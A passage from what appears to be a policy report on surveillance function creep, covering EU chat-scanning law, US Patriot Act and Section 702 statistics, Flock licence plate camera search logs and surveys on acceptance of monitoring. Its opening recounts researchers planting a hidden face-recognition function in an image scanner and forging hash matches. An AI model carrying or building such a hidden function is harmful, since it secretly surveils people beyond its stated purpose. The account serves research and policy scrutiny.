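The hidden function barely reduced the model's performance on its official task. Results varied considerably between targets and were much worse with fewer than 50 training photographs. A single model trained to find all ten people flagged 51% of their new pictures.

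The scanner also needs an entry for the target on its list. One averaged hash worked nearly as well as 100 separate ones. The researchers altered a photograph of a dog, standing in for an illegal image, until its hash equalled the target's, and the picture looked almost unchanged. Someone inspecting the images behind a real list would see an abuse image that appeared to belong there. Such an image might satisfy Apple's rule about two jurisdictions, because both organisations could add it in good faith.

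However, the attacker in this experiment has enough control to supply the model, set the threshold, add an image to the list and see the flagged pictures. Apple wrote its own software and employed its own reviewers, so a government would have needed its help. The danger is greater under a law like the one the European Commission proposed in 2022, which would have a public authority, a new EU centre, supply the detection tools and maintain the list.

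The tested scanner was also much less accurate than Apple's. It wrongly flagged about 2,800 ordinary pictures per million, with or without the hidden function, while Apple reported three errors per hundred million, though the two tests used different pictures and lists. Jain and colleagues estimate that people send 4.5 billion images a day on the main encrypted platforms, so the tested scanner would produce more than 12 million false flags daily, far too many to review. Matches for one person's face would be easy to miss among them, but easier to notice at Apple's error rate. With stricter thresholds, the hidden function still flagged about 65% of the target's new photographs.

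An auditor with photographs of the right person could expose the hidden function, but would have to guess whom to test for. Nobody is known to have found such a function in a working scanner. A company that scans on its own servers has little need for one, because it can already access the pictures and run ordinary face recognition on them.

### Europe's temporary permission

In the European Union, providers scan messages under a temporary legal exemption. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) recounts its history. Until December 2020, messaging and webmail services could scan under general data protection law. A change in the definition of telecoms services then brought them under stricter rules on confidential communications. In July 2021 the EU passed this exemption so that they could voluntarily scan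 for child abuse while lawmakers negotiated permanent rules. In 2024 lawmakers extended it to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission asked for two more years.

This time Parliament insisted on a narrower scope and the governments refused. The talks failed on 16 March (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*, 2026), and the exemption lapsed. The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced they would keep scanning (Agence Europe, *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*).

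In July Parliament voted to revive the exemption but exclude encrypted messages from it (European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026)). The governments accepted this on 23 July, with only Hungary voting against (Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026)). By its new end date, a permission meant to be brief will have lasted almost seven years, apart from a gap of under four months, which looks like a ratchet. But the end date also gave Parliament the leverage to expressly exclude encrypted messages, which the 2021 law had not done.

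#### The law in December 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 applies until 3 April 2028. Its main terms are:

- Messaging and webmail providers may scan for known abuse images, new ones and grooming, meaning an adult's approaches to a child for sexual purposes. The regulation does not require them to scan.
- It excludes audio and any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" also rule out scanning a message on the phone just before encryption.
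- A person must confirm a suspected new image or case of grooming before the provider reports it.
- Providers may keep data on suspected abuse for at most 12 months and only for listed purposes. They may answer police requests for it only in connection with child sexual abuse offences.

Lawmakers wrote the last rule into the exemption, whereas Singapore's TraceTogether had no equivalent at launch. The exemption still does not cover encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

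The EU has not adopted a permanent law. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order providers, including encrypted services, to scan. In November 2025 the member states dropped compulsory scanning from their position and asked to make voluntary scanning permanent. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) describes where the talks stood a year later, drawing partly on a leaked German diplomatic cable. At least nine countries wanted to let providers look for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content.

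That agreement may not hold. Reuter reported on 2 December that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Removing the protection would be the kind of safeguard rollback Naarttijärvi describes. Negotiators are due to meet on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the temporary regulation continues.

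In July 2022, Europol, the EU's police agency, told the Commission that other areas of crime would benefit from detection, according to meeting minutes that Balkan Insight published in *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation* (2023). Commission officials replied that Europol should be realistic, given how sensitive the proposal was. No draft has included those other crimes, but the fear of expansion is more than speculation, because a police agency raised the idea within months of the original proposal.

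### How much scanning helps

Reports from companies are the main evidence that scanning is beneficial. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports worldwide in 2024, mostly from technology companies. In 2023 Google sent it about 1.5 million reports and Apple sent 267. The two companies run different services, but a gap that large suggests Apple's storage held a lot of undetected abuse material. Britain's National Crime Agency says British police arrest about 800 suspects and protect about 1,200 children each month in online abuse cases, though not all of these cases begin with a scan.

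The first legal gap, in 2020 and 2021, offers a rough test of how much scanning contributes to reports. Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU when the rules changed, and over the next 18 weeks NCMEC counted 58% fewer reports about EU users, so scanning had clearly been producing most of the earlier reports. The 2026 gap is less informative because the largest companies said they would keep scanning. The EPP Group, the largest party group in the European Parliament, claimed in *Immediate child protection online is essential* that platforms had missed as many as 55,000 reports a day during that gap. That is about 20 million a year, roughly what NCMEC received from the entire world in 2024, so it can hardly be the loss for Europe alone.

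The number of reports is also a poor measure of how many children are in danger. Facebook found that copies of six videos made up more than half of the material it reported in October and November 2020. Removing a copy still spares the victim another viewing, but it may not lead police to a child they didn't know about. Germany's federal police received more than 200,000 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found that nearly half didn't describe a crime under German law.

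Errors are a greater problem when software looks for new images than when it matches known ones. Hill (2022) reported in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* on a San Francisco father who had photographed his son's infection at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the pictures, and police investigated and cleared him, but Google would not restore his account. The photographs were not on any list of known abuse images, so hash matching alone would not have flagged them. But matching can't find a child whose abuse nobody has yet recorded and reported.

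Child protection groups therefore want a permanent law that covers more than known images. The IWF told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" without a prompt agreement (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). It also considers matching known images effective and compatible with privacy. But nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner and former MEP Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The president of the German Bar Association told Reuter that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily.

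The evidence best supports matching known images on services that can already read them, under a rule that confines the results to child abuse cases. The evidence for scanning on people's phones is much weaker, and errors or a change to the list of images to match would affect far more private material there. The EU should have better figures before it has to decide again. The temporary regulation requires member states to publish, from 2027, how many children they identified and how many offenders they convicted. In early 2028, shortly before the exemption expires, the Commission must report on whether it is proportionate.

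## Official counts and search logs: terrorism powers and licence plate cameras

The United States publishes counts of how often agencies use some of the surveillance powers that its government justified as a way to fight terrorism. Licence plate camera systems provide more detail than these counts because they log every search with the officer's stated reason. Both kinds of record cover routine uses as well as scandals, so they are less skewed by selection than case reports.

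### Search warrants with delayed notice

Police with a warrant generally have to announce themselves before entering a home, which gives the occupant a chance to assert their rights. Section 213 of the Patriot Act let investigators search first and notify the person later if a judge approved the delay. Judges had occasionally accepted such delays before 2001. The Justice Department urged Congress to write the practice into law so that it could investigate terrorists without tipping them off.

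EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, compared that argument with the yearly counts that federal courts must send to Congress.

| Fiscal year | Requests | For drug cases | For terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 (76%) | 37 (0.9%) |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 5,093 (75%) | 31 (0.5%) |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 (84%) | 51 (0.5%) |

In fiscal 2023 the courts received 16,987 requests for delayed-notice warrants and 9,328 requests to extend the delay, according to U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. The combined total was more than twice that of 2013. Judges refused 73 of the warrants. Drug offences accounted for 72% of all the warrants requested, fraud for 6% and weapons offences for 5%.

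The law never confined these warrants to terrorism, so their use in drug cases was not a later expansion of the power. The Department of Justice (2005) said openly that investigators used them for many kinds of crime, including drug crime. It had used them 108 times in the previous 22 months. Anyone who read the bill in 2001 could have seen that it covered ordinary crime, even though the main argument for it was about fighting terrorism.

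The growth is also less certain than it looks. In *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches*, the legal scholar Jonathan Witmer-Rich (2014) found that the number of warrants rose from around 25 in 2002 to 5,601 in 2012. But Witmer-Rich warned that the official counts include other types of search, so they don't show whether secret searches of the kind Congress had in mind are increasing. This means the reports don't work very well for the purpose Congress intended, which was to monitor one intrusive technique.

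### FBI searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the collection includes that message too. FBI staff don't need a warrant to then search the FBI's share of the data for an American's name, phone number or email address. That share covered about 3% of Section 702's 349,823 foreign targets in 2025.

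The FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The last three figures are from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The report attributes the low recent numbers largely to tighter controls, and to caution among staff applying a law that Congress passed in April 2024. More than half of the fall since 2022 came before that law passed.

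The FBI counts these searches in an unusual way:

- Since the 2022 figure, it has counted each search term once a year, however many times staff use it. Earlier published figures included repeats, so they are not comparable.
- One person can account for several terms, such as a name, a passport number and three email addresses.
- Staff can run many searches together as a "batch job". If one of 50 terms in a batch concerns an American, all 50 count as searches for Americans.

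The 7,413 search terms therefore probably involved fewer than 7,413 Americans, though staff may have looked some of them up many times. The FBI estimated that 3,934 of the terms concerned people it was investigating and that it used another 786 mainly to protect the person named, such as someone foreign hackers had targeted.

According to the report, searches of Section 702 data made solely to find evidence of a crime rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. The 2024 law bans most searches of this kind, but the rise isn't clear evidence of repurposing because all 1,081 fell under an exception for legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence, such as prosecutors' duty to look for material that could help the defendant. The FBI also reported that in three years it had opened no ordinary criminal investigations of Americans because of Section 702 data. That count leaves out investigations that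 were already open when agents found the data.

While searches for Americans fell, Congress widened the programme's purpose by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence in the 2024 law. In February 2025 the surveillance court rejected the government's first application to collect on that basis because the rules for two agencies did not protect Americans' information strictly enough. It approved an amended version in April. Because Congress voted openly on the change, it was not function creep by Koops's standard, although the programme now covers drug traffickers as well as the terrorists and spies the public associates with it.

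#### What supporters say it has prevented

Officials have long cited the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009, as a success for Section 702. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, credits the programme with more than half of the FBI's technical reporting on Russia, Iran and China. ODNI says that a search can also clear someone, for instance by showing that a traveller only shares a name with a terrorist.

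In *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, Schneier and Cohn (2026) reply that the security agencies have never published a full cost-benefit analysis of mass surveillance, and that their success stories tend to look weak when examined. A share of reporting does not measure how many attacks were prevented. The Zazi case began with a message to a foreign target, so it is stronger evidence for collecting foreigners' messages than for searching them for information about Americans. That distinction matters because the lawmakers who opposed renewing Section 702 unchanged in 2026 objected mainly to warrantless searches, according to The Record.

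### Licence plate cameras

Flock Safety, an American company, supplies roadside cameras to thousands of police forces and other agencies. 404 Media, a technology news site, notes that Flock usually markets them to communities as a way to stop carjackings and find missing people. Each camera photographs every passing car and records its plate, make, model, colour and other distinguishing features, with the time and place. The system uploads these records to a database that officers can search by plate or description. In June 2025, police in Tempe, Arizona, seem to have searched for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period.

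An agency's cameras form a network, and Flock encourages agencies to share their networks with other agencies. An officer can then search thousands of networks at once, including those in other states. A town that bought cameras to catch car thieves therefore has little control over what officers elsewhere use them to look for.

Sharing cameras between agencies also makes the system unusually easy to study. When an officer searches another agency's cameras, that agency's audit log records who searched, when and for what stated reason. One town's log can therefore reveal searches by police across the country, even if those forces would never release their own logs.

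404 Media obtained the log from Danville, Illinois, in this way. Its article *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reports more than 4,000 searches that local and state police ran for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Flock had no contract with ICE. Immigration agents asked local officers to run searches for them, sometimes as an informal favour. The US Border Patrol also had direct access during a trial in early 2025. Flock has since paused its federal trials, and its chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted that it had not set up separate permissions for federal users.

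#### Protests, schools and loud music

EFF used public records requests to collect logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It looked for entries that mentioned a protest or a related term, compared their dates with those of demonstrations, and found hundreds of searches connected with protests by more than 50 agencies. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, made at least 38, some around a protest against deportation raids. Three agencies searched dozens of times for members of an animal rights group.

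Some of these searches had a good reason. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 of them after a tip that someone meant to harm protesters. EFF accepts that others may have concerned real crimes, although most officers named no offence. Officers often gave only the word "protest" as the reason, which could describe a search for someone who had smashed a window or an attempt to find out who had attended.

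Other entries are clearer. EFF found that school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. A spokesperson defended the searches, saying the district was highly sought after and families lied about their addresses. EFF also identified 26 agencies that had run searches because of noise complaints. A police force in North Carolina logged one search as an employment check. Its chief later said the officer had chosen his words poorly and was really looking into a possible breach of a protective order.

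The police mostly defended these uses as legitimate or blamed the wording. Schools have an interest in who is entitled to a place, and lying on a residency form can be a crime. But a search that shows where a family's car is parked overnight can also show when the family visits a doctor or a place of worship. Few councils would have bought the cameras for that purpose if someone had proposed it at the start.

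### The abortion search in Texas

In May 2025 a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's network of licence plate cameras twice for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy with pills. In the reason field he wrote "had an abortion, search for female". The first search covered a week of records from 17,684 cameras. The second covered a month of records from 83,345 cameras, some of them in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal and state law restricts this kind of search.

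After 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide* revealed the search, the sheriff said the woman's family had feared she would bleed to death. Flock called such coverage misleading and said she was a missing person, never a suspect. Langley told Forbes that "everything's working as it should be."

EFF then obtained the police file. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman. Prosecutors told them Texas law did not allow it. The abortion had taken place more than two weeks before anyone called the police, which makes a medical emergency unlikely. The caller was the woman's partner, whom prosecutors later charged over an assault on her.

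The sergeant partly supported the sheriff's version, writing that officers had mentioned a large amount of blood and that he worried the partner had hurt the woman and her children. But he wrote this almost a month after the search and several days after the first news report, and the lead detective did not mention blood in the sworn account. The sergeant may well have had more than one motive. The file does show that the woman was under investigation, contrary to the claim that she never was.

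Without the log, nobody outside the sheriff's office would have known to ask. The sergeant typed his reason before any controversy arose, so it is better evidence than the later explanations. EFF found the same case number in the log entry and on the incident report, so it could check the stated reason against the report.

### Crimes solved

Flock and its customers say the cameras solve serious crimes. In December 2025, the cameras helped police find the car of the man suspected of the shootings at Brown University and of killing an MIT professor. Such cases matter because a stranger's car may be the only lead the police have.

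It is much harder to say how often police needed the cameras to solve a crime. Schneier and Cohn complain that Flock counts a match in its database as a solved crime. A match may come after officers have already identified the suspect, or it may lead nowhere. A fair test would compare clearance rates in similar cities before and after they installed cameras, and count the cases that police could have solved with a warrant for phone location data. Search logs don't help, because they record why an officer searched but not what happened next.

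### Rates and totals

Hundreds of Flock searches mention a protest, but they are a tiny share of the total, so the company's critics and defenders can both cite accurate figures. The table below uses EFF's dataset of 12 million searches over about 300 days. The protest row uses 500 for "hundreds", and the rates of improper searches are invented for illustration.

| | Share of all searches | Number |
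|---|---|---|
| Searches that mention protests | 0.004% | 500 |
| Improper searches, if one in a thousand is improper | 0.1% | 12,000 |
| Searches with a vague reason | 20% | 2.4 million |
| Improper searches with a vague reason, if 1% of these are improper | 0.2% | 24,000 |

If one search in a thousand were improper, a police chief could correctly say that officers follow the rules 99.9% of the time, but there would still be about 40 improper searches a day. The percentage is more useful for judging how officers usually behave, and the daily count for estimating how many people a regulator should expect to hear from.

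A national rate also doesn't show how individual agencies use the network. Buford's residency checks would make up about 0.003% of the 12 million searches, but they were more than half of that agency's searches. An auditor who looked only at the national rate would miss them, and looking only at Buford would make searches for schools seem far more common nationally than they are.

The misuse rate also depends on what is counted in the total. If a detective looks up the same stolen car 20 times, the number of proper searches rises by 20 and the misuse rate falls, even though nobody has behaved better. Counting investigations or people as well as searches would be more informative. Neither the rate nor the total measures harm, because one search that helps a violent man find his former wife is worse than many that find nothing.

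### What officers write in the reason field

The last two rows of the table matter most because the vague entries could conceal far more misuse than anyone has found. EFF classed about 20% of the searches it reviewed as vague because officers had entered reasons such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query". Most were probably routine police work, since busy officers type as little as they can. But an officer who was stalking someone would presumably write "investigation" too, so the known cases of misuse come mostly from officers who were candid, careless or convinced they were doing nothing wrong.

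The name in the log may be wrong too. According to EFF, some local police lent their logins to federal immigration officers, whose searches would then be logged under the local officer's name. An agency can also withhold the most important details. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Data update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 police in El Cajon, California, released a log of more than 16 million rows with every search reason and plate number blacked out.

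Flock has responded with new controls. Officers must give a reason, the system blocks some searches that state law forbids, and software alerts agencies to suspicious activity. Flock also said it would require officers to select a specific crime. EFF calls the measures "cosmetic at best", since an officer can pick a false reason or reuse a real case number.

The blocking at least stops an honest officer from breaking another state's law by accident, so that criticism is too harsh. But a fixed list of crimes may make outside scrutiny harder. The Texas sergeant could have accurately chosen "death investigation" from such a list, and no journalist would have noticed it among millions of other searches.

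Case numbers would help more if someone regularly checked a sample of them against police files. Section 702 has a similar check. FBI staff must write a justification before searching for an American, and Justice Department lawyers later review samples of the searches. Every agency using Flock has a log of what others did with its cameras, but few have the time or any duty to read it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared Flock with five other government AI systems and found that fragmented systems can escape oversight because they spread responsibility so widely. In the Texas case, the word "abortion" appeared in the logs of 6,809 networks, and it was a news site that raised the alarm.

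### States and cities respond

After the reports on immigration and abortion searches, and after Virginia passed a new law, Flock stopped outside agencies from searching cameras in California, Illinois and Virginia, according to 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool*. It also promised Senator Ron Wyden to protect Oregon's data from immigration and abortion searches by other states. Illinois law already restricted such uses when the Texas sergeant searched cameras there, so the law did not prevent these searches until Flock blocked them in its software.

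Many cities have gone further and dropped Flock. The campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had done so since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, as TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reported. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also counts suspensions and lapsed contracts, and it uses the date of the vote or announcement, which can be well before the cameras are turned off. Flock still has thousands of customers.

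The cities' decisions differ. Los Angeles police let their Flock contract expire in July while they sought stronger protection for the data, according to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026), so they may return to Flock. Tempe switched off all 33 of its cameras in August and said it would not hire another company. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to shut its cameras off, as DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) reported.

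Cancelling a contract doesn't always remove the cameras or end the monitoring. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) describes how Plymouth cancelled after its cameras wrongly flagged the motoring journalist Joel Feder, then waited a month without learning when Flock would take them down. Feder says the police chief eventually unplugged them. Monitoring can also continue because other companies sell similar cameras, as *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026) points out. If a city changes supplier but keeps sharing its records with distant police forces, most of the problem remains.

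The cancellations are still some evidence against the theory that people stop objecting once monitoring becomes familiar. Some of these cities had used the cameras for years, and opposition grew after journalists and campaigners published what the logs contained.

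## Surveys and experiments: do people grow used to monitoring?

A city's decision to drop Flock is weak evidence of what most residents thought of the cameras, because a small group of campaigners can win a council vote. Surveys reach a wider range of people, and because of Covid-19, researchers had an unusual chance to ask the same questions before and after governments introduced a lot of monitoring for a purpose most people supported.

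People comply with monitoring for different reasons. Someone who carries a contact tracing token may approve of it, may dislike it but see no way to stop it, or may need it to get into a shopping centre. Usage figures count all three, but only those who approve are likely to support the next system. These figures therefore can't confirm the claim that a good first use makes people approve of monitoring in general.

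### American attitudes from 2019 to 2021

In *Ctrl-Shift*, Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles (2021) compared how many Americans found four uses of data acceptable in June 2019, in May and June 2020, and in June 2021. The 2019 answers came from a Pew Research Center survey, and the researchers then put the same questions to new respondents, for a total of 6,676 responses. None of the four uses was related to Covid-19, so the answers help show whether acceptance of pandemic monitoring spread to other kinds of monitoring.

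The table gives their results as odds ratios. The odds are the chance that someone finds a use acceptable divided by the chance that they don't, and a ratio below 1 means the odds fell. The ratios are adjusted for age, gender, race, education and party. The last column is an illustration, calculated as if half of people had accepted each use in 2019.

| Use of data | 2019 to 2020 | 2020 to 2021 | 2019 to 2021 | Share accepting in 2021, if 50% did in 2019 |
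|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government collects data on all Americans to assess who might be a terrorist | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 40% |
| DNA testing companies share customers' data with police to solve crimes | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 45% |
| Fitness app shares users' data with heart disease researchers | 1.26 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 55% |
| Social media company checks posts for signs of depression, to offer help | 2.18 | 0.95 | 2.04 | 67% |

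Acceptance fell in the first two rows, although the fall for DNA data is statistically significant only over the full two years. It rose for the two health uses. The health emergency therefore does not seem to have made Americans more tolerant of monitoring in general. The results suggest that acceptance can spread from one health use to another, even one as remote from contact tracing as looking for depression in people's posts, without extending to use by the police.

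A change of survey panel seriously weakens these results. Pew recruits its panel by post, but the 2020 and 2021 respondents came from Cint, a commercial panel that also recruits through online advertisements and frequent flyer programmes. Every significant change in the table compares one panel with the other. Between 2020 and 2021, when the panel stayed the same, none of the four ratios differed significantly from 1. People who join a panel through an online advertisement may be less bothered by a social media company reading their posts, which could account for part of the large rise in the last row. But a panel that was more relaxed about data in general would also have been more accepting of the terrorism programme, and the Cint panel was less accepting of it.

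The change in party attitudes is firmer evidence because it took place within the Cint panel. In 2020, under President Trump, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to accept data collection to find terrorists. By June 2021, after President Biden took office, they were less likely than Democrats to accept it. Goetzen and her co-authors suggest that people worry about what the opposing party will do with their data. If people had simply grown used to being monitored, a change of president should have made little difference.

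Acceptance can also rise without most people approving. Penn LDI's *U.S. Public Skeptical of Sharing Digital Data for COVID-19 Control* describes a July 2020 survey that presented nine data-sharing scenarios to 3,547 American adults and found little support for public health uses, even during the pandemic.

### A surge that fades

Two German studies seem to contradict each other. In *Individual Acceptance of Using Health Data for Private and Public Benefit*, Gerdon, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2020) surveyed a total of 3,502 people in July 2019 and spring 2020. Acceptance of using personal health data to fight an outbreak rose notably between surveys, but acceptance of several other uses barely changed. So in Germany, too, support for pandemic monitoring did not spread to monitoring in general.

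In *Public Perceptions of COVID-19 Digital Contact Tracing Technologies During the Pandemic*, Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues report surveys of 4,357 Germans, in four samples, between March and November 2020. In March, 68% thought it acceptable for the government to access people's medical records to limit the spread of the virus. In November, only 35% did.

Both findings can be right because the studies began at different times. Gerdon and colleagues started before the pandemic and recorded the initial rise in acceptance. Kozyreva and colleagues started in the first lockdown, when acceptance was probably near its peak, and recorded the decline. Their data include no figure from before the pandemic, so we can't tell whether acceptance ended above or below its pre-pandemic level.

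Fading fear doesn't fully explain the decline. By November infections were rising again and Germany was back in lockdown, yet acceptance of access to medical records was at its lowest. Acceptance of collecting data on people's contacts did follow the epidemic, falling from 49% in March over the next two surveys and recovering to 45% in November. Instead of getting used to monitoring, Germans may have become choosier about which measures they thought an epidemic justified.

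Goetzen and colleagues recount that Americans' support for giving up civil liberties in return for security also rose sharply after the attacks of September 2001, then returned to about its earlier level. Concern about government surveillance recovered too. Many of the surveillance powers that this support helped get through Congress lasted much longer than the support itself.

Americans became more worried about privacy as organisations computerised their records and people came into daily contact with databases. The share who said they were concerned about threats to privacy rose from 64% in 1978 to 84% in 1995.

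### Australia, where trust rose

The best evidence for growing acceptance comes from Australia. In *Data trust and data privacy in the COVID-19 period*, Biddle, Edwards and colleagues (2022) asked Australians to rate, from 1 to 10, how much they trusted eight types of organisation to keep their data private. The average rose from 4.78 in October 2018 to 5.70 in May 2020. Among the about 1,800 people who answered both times, trust rose by an average of 0.81 points, so a change in who took part can't explain the result.

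Trust rose for banks, phone companies and online shops as well as for government, even though most of these had little to do with the pandemic. This looks more like a general effect than anything in the American or German data. Concern about personal data also fell between October 2019 and May 2020, but only from 21.4 to 20.8 on a scale from 7 to 28. The share of people who said they avoided disclosing personal information online hardly changed, going from 83.5% to 85.8%.

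Biddle and colleagues doubt that the improvement would last. The people whose trust in data handling rose most tended to be those whose confidence in government had risen. Between January and April 2020, the share of Australians who were confident in the federal government rose from 27% to 57%, while the country had few infections. The questions that came earlier in each survey also differed, which may have influenced the answers. And people who trust a bank to keep their data private may still not want it to collect more or pass it to the police.

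Trust in government could explain why the United States and Australia moved in opposite directions. Both introduced new health monitoring in 2020, so if exposure to monitoring were enough to make people accept it, attitudes should have moved in the same direction. But Americans' trust in their federal government fell during the pandemic, and so did their acceptance of its data collection. In Australia, trust in government and trust in data handling rose. These are correlations in two countries, but the explanation also fits the shift among Republicans after the 2020 election.

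### Singapore before and after the police disclosure

Many Singaporeans were suspicious of TraceTogether well before the government disclosed that police had used it. The South China Morning Post's *Why aren't Singapore residents using the TraceTogether contact tracing app* reported in May 2020 that 45% of poll respondents had heard of the app but not downloaded it, mainly because they did not want the government to trace their movements. Rice Media's *Forget The TraceTogether Data* cites a later poll by the same polling firm, apparently from December 2020, in which 32% doubted that the data would be used only for Covid-19, despite the minister's assurances. Some of these people had probably signed up anyway.

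In *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, Huang, Tay and colleagues report on interviews with 4,097 patients and visitors at a large public hospital between July 2020 and February 2021, both before and after the disclosure. They asked people whether they used TraceTogether and what concerns they had about tracing technology, then used software to score the answers as positive or negative.

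Reported use climbed quickly after the government announced in October that people would need TraceTogether to enter public venues. By mid-February, more than 90% of respondents over 50 were using it, as were between 80% and 90% of younger respondents. The comments became more negative over the same period and were most negative in January 2021, the month of the disclosure. In January and February, about one in six phrases about data security referred to the Criminal Procedure Code, the law that gave police access.

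Use and approval therefore moved in opposite directions, as we would expect if many people complied because they had to. RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt's Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021) summarises a newspaper report in which some users said they would use the app or token less. Huang and colleagues could not have detected this kind of reduced use, because someone who switched the app on only when entering a venue would still have told an interviewer that they used it.

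The sentiment scores are a crude measure. The software gave each word a value between −1 and 1 and added up the values, so the result depends heavily on vocabulary. A man who called the token badly designed and cumbersome scored −2. Another, who feared that the authorities might quietly change what data they collected, scored only −0.5, though his objection was more serious. The researchers also spoke to different people each month, in a hospital, where some may have hesitated to criticise a government health programme. The low point in January is believable because it matches what people said about police access, but we can't tell from the scores how many people changed their minds.

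The same interviews suggest that an appealing purpose makes people more willing to accept the system introduced for it. At the start, 77% of respondents were willing to use TraceTogether. After a two-minute explanation of what tracing tools were for, 90% were, a rise of almost 14 points. There was no comparison group, and some people may have wanted to please the interviewer who had just made the case. The rise also doesn't show whether people will accept a second purpose, and the comments suggest that many in Singapore did not.

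### What makes a system acceptable

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology and one of Gerdon's co-authors, has a theory called "contextual integrity" that predicts this pattern. According to the theory, people judge a flow of data by the norms of the setting it came from, such as medicine or work. They consider whom the data is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of data it is, and the conditions attached. A patient may tell a doctor about an illness but be outraged if an employer asks for the same information. On this theory, people who accept health monitoring have accepted one particular flow of data, and they will judge sending the data to the police separately.

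Researchers test the theory with vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary data uses in which they vary one detail at a time. *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit* (Gerdon, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind, run in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom in December 2022 and May 2023. It varied the type of data, who would receive it and on what conditions. The type of data made a particularly clear difference, and people were most willing to see health data used for the public good. Preferences about who should receive the data differed between countries, so a safeguard that reassures people in one country may be less reassuring in another.

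Kozyreva and colleagues measured the effect of a time limit. In March and April 2020, before Germany had a tracing app, they described one of three imaginary systems to each respondent. The researchers called one "harsh, nearly oppressive", while the other two were compatible with normal privacy standards. Respondents said whether they found the system described to them acceptable, then whether they would accept it with an added safeguard.

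| Imaginary system | Acceptable as described | With deletion after six months | With a different safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 55–56% | 69% | 79–80% if people could opt out |
| Mild | 61–64% | 71–72% | 74–79% if data stayed on the phone |
| Bluetooth, from Apple and Google | 59% | 67% | – |

A promise to delete the data and stop tracking after six months raised acceptance of the severe system by about 13 points. Acceptance of the severe and mild systems differed by only 5 to 9 points, even though respondents rated the severe one as a greater threat to privacy and harder to refuse. A believable end date apparently mattered more to them than how intrusive the system was.

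This helps to explain why officials make such promises, and why breaking them matters. If people accept an intrusive system because it is due to end in six months, and the government then extends it, we can't infer from their earlier approval that they accept the extended system. The same is true if they accepted it because of safeguards that the government later rolls back.

The effect may be smaller in practice. Each respondent had just judged the system without the safeguard, which invites a more favourable second answer. People also judge imaginary systems more generously than real ones. Germany's actual app stored data on users' phones, yet only 36% of respondents in September and 41% in November said they had downloaded it. The main reasons for refusing were privacy concerns and a belief that the app didn't work. Some people selected "normalizing government tracking" from a list of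 reasons, so they refused the first use partly because they feared later ones.

### Changes that only look like changes of mind

Some apparent shifts in opinion come from changes in who is being surveyed. For *COVID-19 Contact Tracing and Privacy*, Simko, Chang and colleagues (2020) ran repeated online surveys from April to November 2020, mostly with 100 people each, and found that views on privacy were roughly stable. They warn that people without a tracing app may seem to grow more concerned about privacy because the less concerned leave that group by installing one.

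Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 are worried about privacy and 60 are not. If 40 of the unworried people install the app, the worried make up two-thirds of those who haven't, although nobody has changed their mind. Similarly, if everyone who objects to a system leaves, a survey of its remaining users will find them more comfortable with it, and a company could mistake this for evidence that people have got used to being monitored.

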